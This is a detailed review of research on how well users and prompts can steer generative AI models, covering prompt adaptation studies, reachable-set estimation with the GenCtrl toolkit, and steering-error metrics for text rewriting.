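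*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence that users adapt, from a larger experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 1,893 people to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote every prompt without their knowledge, and gave them at least ten attempts to reproduce a picture. People using plain DALL-E 3 came closer to the picture than those using DALL-E 2, by a modest 0.19 standard deviations. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3, they got 51% of that gain. The rest came from the prompts that DALL-E 3 users had written, which were 24% longer on average. Those longer prompts brought no significant benefit when the researchers ran them on DALL-E 2, so people had adapted their prompts to what their own model could use.

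In the same experiment, automatic rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage. GPT-4, which did the rewriting, often added irrelevant details or changed what the user meant. Blind rewriting could still succeed in Vafa and colleagues' experiment because they kept the best of several rewrites and ignored those that made matters worse, whereas Jahani and colleagues averaged over all rewrites. A rewriter can be useful for suggesting variations but harmful when users can't turn it off. Jahani and colleagues took their target pictures from outside the models, mostly from stock-photo sites, so their similarity scores combine the producibility and steerability gaps.

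### Why steerability can't be reported alone

A model that answers every prompt with the same picture is perfectly steerable, because any goal sampled from its outputs is that picture, and every user reproduces it on the first attempt. The model is also useless, because its producibility gap is enormous for anyone who wants something else.

Vafa and colleagues showed a milder version of this with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. They restricted the model to one, two or three seeds and repeated the reproduction test, drawing the goals from the restricted model. To estimate producibility, they took 50 images made by models outside the Stable Diffusion family and searched up to 30 combinations of prompt and seed for the closest match to each. With fewer seeds, people reproduced the goals more closely, but the model's best matches to the outside images were worse. The search might have missed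 the best prompt, but it was equally rough for all the versions.

The two qualities need not conflict across different models. DALL-E 3 is more sophisticated than DALL-E 2, and its users did no worse at reproducing its images. But the restricted-seed result complicates comparisons, because each model supplies the goals for its own test. If one language model writes every headline in much the same style and another has a wide range, users of the first have easier goals. The first model's smaller steerability gap might then reflect its narrow range rather than a better ability to follow directions.

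### Users who have no finished picture in mind

The reproduction test gives people a complete goal before they type anything, but writers often discover what they want only when they see it. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) presents a writing tool based on this observation. The tool samples several responses to the user's prompt, finds the directions in the model's activations along which the responses differ most, and turns up to three of these directions into labelled sliders. Moving a slider applies activation steering to the draft.

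Sixteen people revised texts using Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, both with the sliders and with typed instructions only. They reported less effort and frustration with the sliders and about the same success. Fifteen of the 16 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. The sample is small and the results are self-reported, but the last result suggests that people using only typed instructions may miss useful changes because they don't think to ask for them. The reproduction test can't detect this loss because it doesn't require users to work out what they want.

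When the goal was fixed, choosing between images also worked better than describing the goal in words. In another experiment by Vafa and colleagues, 500 people used an older image model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some refined their prompts as before. Others wrote one prompt and then, in each round, either picked one of two variations on the current image or kept the current one. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to decide how different the variations should be, the final image was closer to the goal than the first 74% of the time, compared with 55% for typed prompts, and the average gain was more than twice as large. Part of the advantage may come from the option to keep an image, because the researchers scored the last attempt of people who typed prompts even if an earlier one was better.

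In a medical trial closer to everyday use, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of symptoms and asked them to name relevant conditions and decide what care to seek. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full descriptions directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and a control group using their usual methods, mostly web searches, did better than the people using the models.

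Only some of that loss is a steerability gap. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, depending on the model, so in about three in ten they never gave a useful answer. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read, the user's first message left out information the model needed. The larger loss came afterwards, when users saw a relevant condition but didn't report it. This is partly understandable, since only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct.

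Better models may help users less than their test scores imply. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) had people answer exam questions by chatting with a model. GPT-4o outscored Llama 3.1 8B by 25 percentage points when the models answered alone, but by 5 to 9 points when people used them. Users left out parts of the question, which hurt the stronger model. They also sometimes caught mistakes, and the weaker model made more of these.

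All the language models in the headline, medical and exam studies date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. The evidence on recent image models is mixed. In *The Image Reconstruction Game* (2026), one model described a picture and another drew it over several rounds. Extra rounds brought the drawing closer to the original when Gemini 3.1 drew it, but had almost no effect or made it less accurate when GPT-Image-1.5 did.

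That experiment can't show how well people would do, because a model wrote the descriptions. Bean and colleagues tested this kind of substitution by having language models play the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did, and they did well in different scenarios than people did.

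## Estimating which outcomes can be reached from any starting prompt

GenCtrl, a toolkit that Cheng and colleagues released in January 2026, runs thousands of automated conversations to estimate the range of results a user could get, such as every level of formality, and whether that range depends on what came earlier in the conversation. The reproduction test does neither, since it only measures how close people come to one attainable goal they are given.

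### Searching for a prompt that works

Researchers first applied control theory to prompting in 2023. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) defines "meaning" mathematically and argues that, if only meaningful texts are considered, the right prompts can steer a chatbot to any state, and that an adversary could do the same. Cheng and colleagues object that such theories often rest on impractical assumptions.

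In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) took short passages from Wikipedia and picked a target for the next token, the word or word fragment that the model would write next. A search program then looked for up to ten tokens to put before the passage that would make the model choose the target. Across Falcon 7B, Falcon 40B and Llama 7B, the search succeeded for over 97% of the tokens that came next in the article and at least 85% of the 75 tokens that each model ranked as most likely. When the targets came from the whole vocabulary, it succeeded for 46% on Falcon 7B.

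A successful search proves that a target is reachable, but a better search might reach targets that this one missed, so these percentages are lower bounds. Bhargava and colleagues also proved an upper bound, a condition under which no prompt of a given length can produce a given output. Their theorem covers only a single self-attention layer, the part of the network that passes information between positions in the text, and not a whole model. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey, still presents the subject in terms of these two kinds of bound. A user who wants a moderately formal paragraph cannot learn from either bound whether a few rounds of ordinary requests will produce one.

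### A conversation as a control system

Cheng and colleagues describe a conversation with four components from control theory. The state, x, is the text at the current turn, which is the starting prompt at first and then each reply from the model. The control input, u, is what the user sends. The dynamics, φ, are the model, which turns the conversation so far into the next reply. The readout, h, converts that reply into a measured value, y.

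Suppose a user asks for a string of five characters and the model replies "A string". The user points out the mistake, and the model replies "Cake". After another correction, it replies "Cakes". The readout here is the character count, which goes from 8 to 4 to 5. The user can only read replies and send messages. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) point out in *Controllable AI* that this makes a conversation harder to control than the model's internal activations, which an engineer can read and change directly. Because the method uses only messages and replies, it needs no access to the model's internals.

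The reachable set contains every outcome that some sequence of inputs can produce from one starting prompt, x₀, after t turns:

R(x₀, U, t) = { y : some inputs u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ in U give yₜ = y }

where U is the set of inputs the user may send. The controllable set contains the outcomes that are in the reachable set of every starting prompt. A single awkward starting prompt can remove an outcome from it, so Cheng and colleagues relax the requirement. Their α-controllable set contains the outcomes that are reachable from at least a share 1 − α of starting prompts.

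The paper's example has four starting prompts: an empty one, "Hi", "Hello" and "Hey". The user can ask for a sentence of any length from 1 to 10. Lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 are each reachable from three of the four prompts, though not always the same three. All four lengths therefore belong to the relaxed set with α = 0.25, but not to the strict set.

### Why text has to be sorted into bins

A formality score can take any value from 0 to 1, but a model with a vocabulary of V tokens can write at most V^τ different texts of τ tokens. Because that number is finite, there are gaps between the texts' scores, and perhaps no text scores exactly 0.3.

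Cheng and colleagues adapted an engineering sampling method for physical systems. The original method returns the whole interval between the extremes, so for a model that writes only at formality 0.1 and 0.9, it would wrongly include everything in between. Cheng and colleagues instead choose a tolerance, γ, and divide the scale into N bins of that width. A tolerance of 0.1 gives ten bins for formality. Outcomes that are already separate, such as "even" and "odd", don't need to be divided.

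GenCtrl also sets a threshold, p, and ignores any outcome that occurs in less than that share of runs when the inputs are drawn at random from a chosen distribution. It therefore estimates whether a particular way of asking produces an outcome reasonably often, whereas Bhargava and colleagues searched in 2023 for any short string of tokens that produced the outcome, however strange the string.

### How many conversations the estimate needs

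To estimate the reachable set of one starting prompt, the program draws an input at random, runs the conversation for t turns and measures the last reply. It does this m times and keeps every outcome it has seen. On a continuous scale it also keeps everything within γ of a measured value. The number of runs has to satisfy

m ≥ max(N, log(δ_R/N) / log(1 − p))

where δ_R is the accepted chance of missing an outcome that should be in the set. The formula follows from a short argument. If an outcome occurs in at least a share p of runs, the chance that m runs all miss it is at most (1 − p)^m. With N outcomes, the chance of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)^m. Setting that equal to δ_R and solving for m gives the second term. The first term is there because the program can't see N different outcomes in fewer than N runs.

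Cheng and colleagues checked this bound on Gemma3-4B, a small open model from Google. They approximated the true distribution of formality scores with 10,000 replies, then repeated the estimate 200 times at each of several sample sizes. The formula required 104 runs for 95% confidence, but about 40 were enough in practice, so the bound was conservative in this one setting.

To estimate the controllable set, the program draws k starting prompts, estimates the reachable set of each with m runs, and keeps only the outcomes that appear in all k estimates. The number of starting prompts has to satisfy

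k ≥ log(ε · δ_C) / log(1 − α)

Here ε is the limit on the total weight of outcomes wrongly kept in the estimate, and δ_C is the accepted chance of exceeding that limit. An outcome reachable from less than a share 1 − α of starting prompts passes all k checks with probability below (1 − α)^k. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far above its average, the chance of exceeding ε is at most (1 − α)^k / ε, so k is chosen to make this at most δ_C.

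With ten bins, p = 0.05 and δ_R = 0.001, log(0.0001) / log(0.95) is 179.6, so each starting prompt needs 180 runs. With ε = δ_C = 0.05 and α = 0.1, log(0.0025) / log(0.9) is 56.9, so the test needs 57 starting prompts. The total is 57 × 180 = 10,260 conversations.

The guaranteed confidence in the final result is (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)^k, because all k reachable sets must be right. In this example k is 57, so the confidence is 0.95 × 0.999⁵⁷, or about 90%. A tester who chose the usual 0.05 for δ_R would need only 104 runs per prompt, but would have almost no confidence in the result, because 0.95⁵⁷ is about 0.05. GenCtrl avoids this by searching for the combination of δ_R and δ_C that reaches the desired overall confidence with the fewest runs. The table compares both choices with the settings of the formality experiment, where δ_R is calculated from the published numbers.

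| δ_R | Starting prompts | Runs per prompt | Conversations | Guaranteed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 57 | 104 | 5,928 | 5% |
| 0.001 | 57 | 180 | 10,260 | 90% |
| about 0.0003 (formality experiment) | 61 | 204 | 12,444 | 95% |

### Outcomes that the estimate wrongly keeps or drops

The estimated set can contain outcomes that don't meet the definition. Suppose that, from every starting prompt, 4% of runs end in a certain bin. That is below the 5% threshold, so the bin should not count as reachable from any of them. But 180 runs from one prompt will almost certainly end in that bin at least once, and the chance that this happens for all 57 starting prompts is about 96%. The proof of the second bound assumes that each reachable set is accurate, whereas the first bound guarantees only that the set leaves nothing out. An outcome at 4% is hardly less controllable than one at 5%,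 so this error matters little near the threshold. It matters more if a tester assumes that a user can easily get any outcome in the set.

The estimate can also make the opposite and more serious error of dropping an outcome that belongs in the set. Cheng and colleagues write that it has no false negatives, but this can't be right for the relaxed set. When α = 0.1, an outcome that is reachable from 95% of starting prompts belongs in that set. But the program keeps only outcomes it has seen from every starting prompt, so if the other 5% never produce this outcome, the outcome survives 57 checks only about 5% of the time. An outcome that is reachable from 99% of starting prompts would survive only 56% of the time. The procedure therefore comes close to testing the strict definition, and a finding that a model is "not controllable" may come from one or two bad starting prompts. Counting the share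 of starting prompts that reach each outcome would fix this without extra runs.

### Formality in three small models

In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B for a story with a formality chosen at random between 0% and 100%. The starting prompts were conversation openings written by another model and unrelated to formality. After each miss, the model received an automatic message with the requested score, the score it had produced, and whether its answer was too formal or too informal. Each conversation had up to five turns. The first request included five example sentences, at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, in one condition and no examples in the other.

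Without examples, none of the three models could reach the whole range by the fifth turn, although their coverage grew over the turns. All three tended towards formal text. With examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range by the fifth turn, while SmolLM3-3B covered 57%. One turn with examples gave Qwen and Gemma wider coverage than five turns without them, so examples helped these two models more than feedback did, while SmolLM3 gained more from feedback.

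Five replies scoring 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would be enough for full coverage from one starting prompt, because the estimate includes everything within 0.1 of a measured score. The readout also measured only formality. Asked for a story at 25.65%, Qwen3-4B first adapted the 25% example, "Wow I'm so tired.", into "wow i'm so tired of this weather", which scored 12.27%. After one correction it wrote "i'm really fed up with the rain today", which scored 25.24% and ended the conversation. Neither reply is a story, but the five examples were also single sentences.

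The models tended to overshoot despite this feedback, most visibly when Qwen and Gemma had examples. In one conversation, the requested score was 96.31%, and Qwen's first reply scored 99.72%. After being told that this was too formal, Qwen wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once." Over the next three turns, it changed "at once" to "immediately", then to "without delay", and then back to "at once", while the scores stayed near 99.6%. This miss is within the tolerance, so it still counts as reaching the target, but Qwen was clearly not using the feedback to write less formally.

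### Reaching every level without following requests

Coverage is the share of possible outcomes that the estimated controllable set contains. Calibration is how closely the outcome matches the request. A model could have full coverage and very poor calibration. Suppose it reversed every requested formality level, writing at 0.9 when asked for 0.1 and at 0.1 when asked for 0.9. Every level would be reachable, but a user who didn't know about the reversal would almost always get the wrong one.

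Cheng and colleagues therefore report calibration separately, using two correlations and the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between the requested and measured values. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B both had full coverage of formality, but Qwen's outputs matched the requested values more closely, with a median error of 0.09 across starting prompts.

Image models provide the clearest real example of coverage without calibration. Cheng and colleagues asked for pictures with colour saturations from 0% to 100%. Two models, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced the full range, but the correlation between requested and delivered saturation was below 0.1, so the requests had almost no influence on the result. Asking for 40% saturation would not help someone who needed it, but they could generate many pictures and keep one at that level.

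Conversely, when asked for an even or an odd number, SmolLM3-3B was highly accurate on average but was not controllable over both outcomes according to the estimate. The procedure drops an outcome as soon as one starting prompt fails to produce it, so a model that produces the requested outcomes from nearly every starting prompt could still get this result.

Coverage on one task is also a poor predictor of coverage on another. When given examples, Qwen3-4B covered the whole range of formality but only 7% of the range of average word length in a sentence. On the word-length task, it tended to produce stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat". Gemma3-4B covered 61% of the word-length range and SmolLM3-3B covered 18%.

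### Larger models reach more, but still miss the request

To test whether model size helps, Cheng and colleagues ran the formality task without examples on five Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). They report the conversation length as five turns in the text but one turn in the results caption. Coverage rose steadily with model size. Calibration improved most between 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, then levelled off.

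At 14 billion parameters, the mean error was still about 0.25. A model that picked its formality at random would have a mean error of about 0.33, and one that always wrote at exactly 0.5, whatever the request, would match the largest Qwen at 0.25. The 14B model's formality did rise with the requested level, but on average it was no closer to that level than a constant 0.5 would be. The 4B model with five examples did much better than the 14B model without them, so on this task a better prompt helped more than a larger model.

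Larger Qwen models also did better at producing strings of a given length and sentences of a given average word length. On the word-length task, the improvement came abruptly at 4 billion parameters. All of this evidence comes from one family of small models, so the trend may not hold for the much larger models behind commercial products.

### Where the guarantee stops

The bounds hold for any model, but only for the combination of inputs, starting prompts and readout that the tester has chosen. In the formality task, the inputs were a fixed sentence with a number in it. Cheng and colleagues confirmed by hand that some request could produce text near both ends of the scale, so "not controllable" here means that this wording didn't reliably produce the requested formality. Another request, such as "make it sound like a text to a friend", might have succeeded. The starting prompts were also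 easy, because the experiment was set up to avoid conflicts such as an already very formal conversation, which could make informal text harder to get. A different formality scorer would require a new test, and any errors in the scorer lead to errors in the estimated set.

When a model picks its words at random instead of always taking the most likely one, p covers chance in both the choice of request and the choice of words. An outcome in the reachable set then occurs often enough across all the runs, but repeating the request that produced it may not produce it again. Cheng and colleagues found the same broad pattern with random sampling, though the models followed requests less closely.

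The guarantee also doesn't cover outcomes rarer than p, which affects even the average word length task. With a tolerance of 0.1 letters and a range from 2 to 10, there are 80 bins, so a model that followed every request perfectly would land in each bin in only 1.25% of runs. Since p was 5%, the first bound doesn't ensure that the program will find any of these bins. The large differences between the three models on this task are still informative, but the stated confidence doesn't apply to them.

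Rare outcomes matter more when they are dangerous. If a model gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 conversations, 180 runs will miss it 84% of the time, yet a product with a million conversations would produce about 1,000 such replies. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that heavy use can turn low-probability outputs into "eventual certainties". Lowering p is possible but requires many more runs, so some researchers extrapolate instead. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, fits a line through the ten riskiest, and extends it to the number of queries expected in use. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to forecast the worst risks among the other 70%. These methods can address much rarer events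 than GenCtrl can, but they assume that the risk beyond the test data follows the pattern within it, an assumption GenCtrl's first bound does not need.

Finally, the number of runs grows quickly when a tester wants to control several properties together. Ten levels each of formality, length and reading difficulty make 1,000 combinations. For all of them to count as reachable, each must occur in at least a share p of runs, so p can be at most 0.001. With δ_R = 0.001, each starting prompt then needs 13,809 runs, and 57 starting prompts need about 787,000. Fewer runs may be enough if the properties move together, because the model then produces fewer of the combinations. But a user who wants text that is more formal and no harder to read needs the combinations that such a model doesn't produce. Cheng and colleagues suggest using coarser categories, such as "safe" and "unsafe". This keeps the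 number of runs manageable, but the test no longer shows how far a reply fell from what the user asked for.

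## Measuring the distance between the requested change and the change made

Chang and colleagues measure how far each reply is from the request in several properties at once. They need only 2,048 rewriting requests to test a model because they don't try to establish which combinations of properties it can reach.

### Source, goal and rewrite as points

The method gives every text a position, with one coordinate for each measured property. Let z₀ be the position of the source text, z* the position the user wants, and ẑ the position of the rewrite. Steering error is the straight-line distance from the rewrite to the goal:

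steering error = ‖z* − ẑ‖

Suppose formality and reading difficulty both run from 0 to 1, and the source text is at (0.4, 0.4). The user wants it more formal but no harder to read, so the goal is (0.7, 0.4). The model returns a text at (0.6, 0.6). That is 0.1 short on formality and 0.2 too high on difficulty, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22.

To separate errors of amount from unrequested changes, Chang and colleagues draw a line from the source through the goal and split the miss into a part along the line and a part at right angles to it:

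miscalibration = (miss along the line) / ‖z* − z₀‖

orthogonality = (miss at right angles to the line) / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

In the example, the line runs along the formality axis. The text moved 0.2 along it instead of the requested 0.3, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. The text also moved 0.2 at right angles to the line, which makes the total distance moved √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.28, so orthogonality is 0.2/0.28, or 0.71.

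Miscalibration is relative to the distance the user asked for, and orthogonality is relative to the distance the text moved. The table shows both measures for four possible rewrites of the same text.

| Rewrite | Position | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Barely edited | (0.42, 0.44) | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
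| The example above | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Too formal and harder to read | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

Miscalibration has no sign, so it is 0.33 for both the rewrite that stops short and the one that goes too far. Orthogonality measures the direction of the change, not its size. It equals the sine of the angle between the requested and actual changes, so 0.71 corresponds to 45 degrees. The barely edited text has the worst orthogonality in the table, although a reader would hardly notice the edits. The last two rewrites are equally hard to read, but the more formal one has a lower orthogonality because it changed more overall.

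Orthogonality can be high even when the model changes only properties the user named, if it changes them in the wrong proportions. If a user asks for 0.3 more formality and 0.3 more length, and the model adds 0.6 of formality and no length, its miscalibration is 0 and its orthogonality is 0.71.

### The test

Chang and colleagues chose four properties that a program can calculate, so that a poor result would reflect the model and not an unreliable judge. Formality is the part-of-speech score, and length is the number of words. Reading difficulty is the Flesch-Kincaid grade:

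grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

To measure variety of vocabulary, the program reads through the text and, after each word, divides the number of different words in the current stretch by the total number of words in it. When the ratio falls below a threshold, usually 0.72, the program starts a new stretch. The score is the average length of these stretches, so repetitive text scores low.

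To put the four properties on one scale, the researchers measured them in 8,303 news articles, Reddit posts, passages from novels and television recaps. For each property, they rescaled the middle 95% of values to run from 0 to 1, then set lower values to 0 and higher values to 1.

| Property | Value at 0 | Value at 1 | Change worth 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty (US school grade) | 2.8 | 12.9 | 1 grade |
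| Formality score | 40.4 | 69.1 | 2.9 points |
| Variety of vocabulary | 44.8 | 128.5 | 8.4 words |
| Length | 78 | 1,509 | 143 words |

They then drew 64 source texts, giving unusual texts more weight so that the sample would cover the scale evenly, and set 32 goals for each. Each goal moves three of the four properties, picked at random, up or down by 0.1 to 0.7 and leaves the fourth unchanged. Rare combinations therefore come up about as often as common ones. When the researchers dropped the extra weight on unusual texts, the scores got slightly worse, so odd source texts don't explain the models' failures. They still sampled the goals evenly, so this check doesn't show how well models handle the most common requests.

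The prompt describes a change below 0.2 as "slightly" more or less, one above 0.5 as "much" more or less, and anything in between as simply "more" or "less". It also forbids any other change, even if the result sounds awkward. A model can't tell from "more formal" whether the goal is 0.34 or 0.41, so the researchers sort both the requested and the actual changes into the same bins before scoring them. This keeps small errors of degree from lowering the score. Binning may also exaggerate small side effects, because one boundary is at zero, so a drift of 0.01 falls in the same bin as one of 0.19.

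### Larger models judge the amount better but still drift

Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, and GPT-4.1 had the lowest median of any model on a single attempt, at 0.429. Choosing a random level for each property would give 0.770. Returning the text unchanged would be a better baseline because it is harder to beat. If the source texts cover the scale evenly, the sampling rules imply that an unchanged copy would have an error of roughly 0.65, before binning. By that estimate, the best models covered only about a third of the distance to the goal.

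Llama 3.3 70B also had the best median orthogonality, 0.718, so its typical rewrite moved at about 46 degrees to the requested direction. A move in a random direction among four properties would have a median orthogonality of about 0.91, so the models followed the requested direction better than chance, but still poorly.

Larger models were better at judging how much to change. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version, while orthogonality dropped only slightly and steering error didn't improve with size. Miscalibration and orthogonality can both fall without reducing steering error because they have different denominators. In the two-property example, a rewrite at (0.6, 0.66) has a miscalibration of 0.33 and an orthogonality of 0.79, both better than for the barely edited text. Its steering error is the same 0.28 because it moved much further off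 course as well as much further towards the goal.

Some of the drift follows a pattern. When the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B to change only reading difficulty, the texts it made harder also became more formal. Its median steering error was 0.404 when a request moved difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions. The largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models they tested also did worse on the opposed requests. *Measuring Steerability in Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper that took a similar approach, had already attributed poor steerability to links between the changes users request and the other changes the model makes.

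These links between properties may come from the source texts. To check, Chang and colleagues statistically removed the variation in Llama 3.1 8B's rewrites that the source text and the instruction could explain. Many of the remaining correlations had the opposite sign to those in the source texts, which suggests that the model adds its own links. The check was small and covered only one model, which could still have learned the links from its training data.

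### Better prompts, more attempts or more training

Changing the prompt was the easiest remedy but did the least about side effects, and orthogonality stayed high under every prompt. The researchers tried asking the model to plan its edits first, giving it a scale from 1 to 10, and adding concrete advice such as using fewer contractions. Adding the advice and dropping the instruction not to change anything else cut the median miscalibration of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.667 to 0.444. That instruction may have made the model too cautious to make the requested changes.

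Best-of-N sampling generates N rewrites and keeps the one with the lowest steering error. With four attempts, the small Llama reached a median error of 0.404 and an orthogonality of 0.673, better than any model managed with one attempt. Each further doubling of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031, so after the five doublings from 4 to 128 attempts, the error was still at least about 0.25.

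This experiment separates ability from reliability. If a model produces a good rewrite in 2% of attempts, a user who asks once will almost never get one, but 128 attempts will include at least one about 92% of the time. The small Llama could therefore write texts that were closer to the request than its usual output. A text that never turns up in 128 attempts might still turn up in 10,000. The method also needs a program that can recognize the best attempt, because a user who can't calculate a formality score would have to read all 128.

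Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to make good rewrites more common. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on requests to change either reading difficulty or formality, and rewarded it for a low steering error. The table gives averages for 1,024 requests about 64 texts held out from training. These averages can't be compared with the medians above, because this test covers two properties instead of four and changes one at a time.

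| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one attempt | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Untrained, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

An unchanged copy has a miscalibration of 1, so the untrained model's average of 0.986 was hardly better than leaving the text alone. In 135 of the 1,024 cases it returned the source text word for word, which also kept its orthogonality low. After the model was trained on steering error, it stopped copying, and its average error fell well below that of the best of 128 untrained attempts. Its orthogonality rose slightly. Since the trained model changed the texts much more, a similar orthogonality probably means larger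 side effects in absolute terms.

The last two rows show the problem with rewarding only half of the measure. The model trained only on miscalibration came closer to the requested amount of change, but its orthogonality more than doubled. The model trained only on orthogonality made almost no sideways movement, but it missed the requested amount by more than if it had copied the text unchanged. Orthogonality is just as low for a text that moves too far, or in exactly the opposite direction, as for one that stops at the goal.

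The researchers also gave the trained model requests to change both properties at once, which it had not been trained on. Before training, average orthogonality was 0.114 higher when the two changes were opposed than when they went together. After training the gap was 0.005, which Chang and colleagues interpret as more independent control of the two properties. But the gap closed mostly because scores worsened on the easier requests, where the changes went together, from 0.216 to 0.322. Scores on the opposed requests barely improved, from 0.330 to 0.317.

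### Can the properties vary independently?

The method assumes a writer can change each property without changing the others. This is possible under the formulas, because Flesch-Kincaid is based on syllables and sentence length, while the formality score is based on parts of speech. It is harder in actual English, because replacing "I" with a noun phrase raises the formality score but usually also adds longer words, which changes the Flesch-Kincaid score.

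A good writer can offset longer words with shorter sentences. The trained model did this in at least one case, the social-media post that the untrained Llama had made more formal but harder to read. Like the untrained Llama, it used longer words, raising the average from 1.1 to 1.4 syllables, which adds about 3.5 grades to the reading level. But it also cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, which subtracts 3.9 grades, so the post became more formal and slightly easier to read.

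Other pairs of properties also interfere with each other. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) asked three models of 11 to 14 billion parameters for texts at five levels of one property, with or without a second property in the request. GPT-4.1 compared the texts in pairs, and the researchers calculated how well its ranking matched the requested order, with 1 as a perfect match. When Gemma 3 12B continued stories, the match for clarity was 0.92 on its own and 0.35 when the prompt also set a level of politeness. That level was fixed within each comparison, so adding a second request was enough to disrupt the first. The effect depends on the model and the pair. For formality and assertiveness in written arguments, Gemma and Qwen3 14B stayed at 0.85 or above on both properties, while Llama 3.2 11B fell below 0.5 on both when the level of the second property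 varied at random.

Some side effects may be unavoidable, and nobody has measured how many. Chang and colleagues keep each coordinate of a goal within the scale, but they don't check that a text with that combination of coordinates exists. A goal can also require adding about 1,000 words to a 100-word anecdote, which a model can only do by inventing material, even when instructed to change nothing else. Giving the same requests to professional editors would provide a realistic minimum for steering error. Without that minimum, we know that an error of 0.45 is worse than 0.25, but not how far it is from the best anyone could do.

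### Is one school grade worth 143 words?

A distance across four properties only makes sense if a tenth of the scale matters equally in each. Here, being one grade too hard counts the same as being 143 words too long. This equivalence depends on the collection of source texts, so a different collection could reverse a comparison. Suppose one model misses by two grades and another by 200 words. Their errors are 0.20 and 0.14, so the second looks better. If the longest source texts had been around 800 words, the second model's error would have been 0.28 and the first would have looked better.

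The length scale also distorts the meaning of "much". The test defines "much longer" as a change of more than 0.5, which requires over 700 extra words even if the source is a 100-word post. If a model tripled that post to 300 words, the test would count it as only "slightly" longer. Most users would call it much longer, so some of the reported miscalibration comes from the test defining "much" differently than users do.

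Chang and colleagues acknowledge that models may not interpret "slightly" and "much" as they do. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) tested such words on numbers, which are easier to compare than texts. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked what share of their time architects should spend on innovation. When set to give its most likely answer, it chose 50% every time the prompt said they should spend "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" or "mildly" more. The starting point often mattered more than the word. When the prompt gave the current share as 75%, the median answer was 80% for all ten words, from "slightly" to "drastically". The same model can therefore make changes of different sizes in response to the same request, depending on the text it starts from.

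Models can still miss the target when a prompt states it as a number instead of in words. *RephQA* (2025), which tests the readability of models' answers to public health questions, asked for Flesch-Kincaid grades of 6, 9, 12 and 15. The models adjusted their writing in the right direction but missed the requested grades.

### Do the formulas measure what users mean?

One of the trained model's rewrites shows how far a readability formula can depart from a reader's judgment. The model was asked to make a news article about a television judge much more informal and change nothing else. Its rewrite described her as "just totally getting roasted on Twitter right now", and the formality score fell from 56.7 to 39.4, the bottom of the scale. But the Flesch-Kincaid grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6 because filler lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33, even though the words themselves became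 shorter. This rise accounted for all of the remaining steering error of 0.267, although few readers would find the chatty version almost three grades harder.

Chang and colleagues also compared their LLM judge, Llama 3.1 8B, with the other formulas. The judge and the formula agreed on the direction of change in 73% of cases for reading difficulty (the same as for formality), 67% for variety of vocabulary and 84% for length. The figure for length reflects the judge more than the formula, because a word count can't be wrong. The judge was a small model, and it was asked which text was "more verbose", which is not quite the same as longer. Agreement with human readers would be better evidence, but the study doesn't provide it.

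### Newer models

The newest models that Chang and colleagues tested, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, came out in the first half of 2025. The public software for running the test, MLD3's *Measuring the steerability of large language models*, also works with Gemma 3, Phi-4 and Mistral 3 and accepts new properties. It includes no scores for later models, so it is unknown whether current models drift less on this measure.

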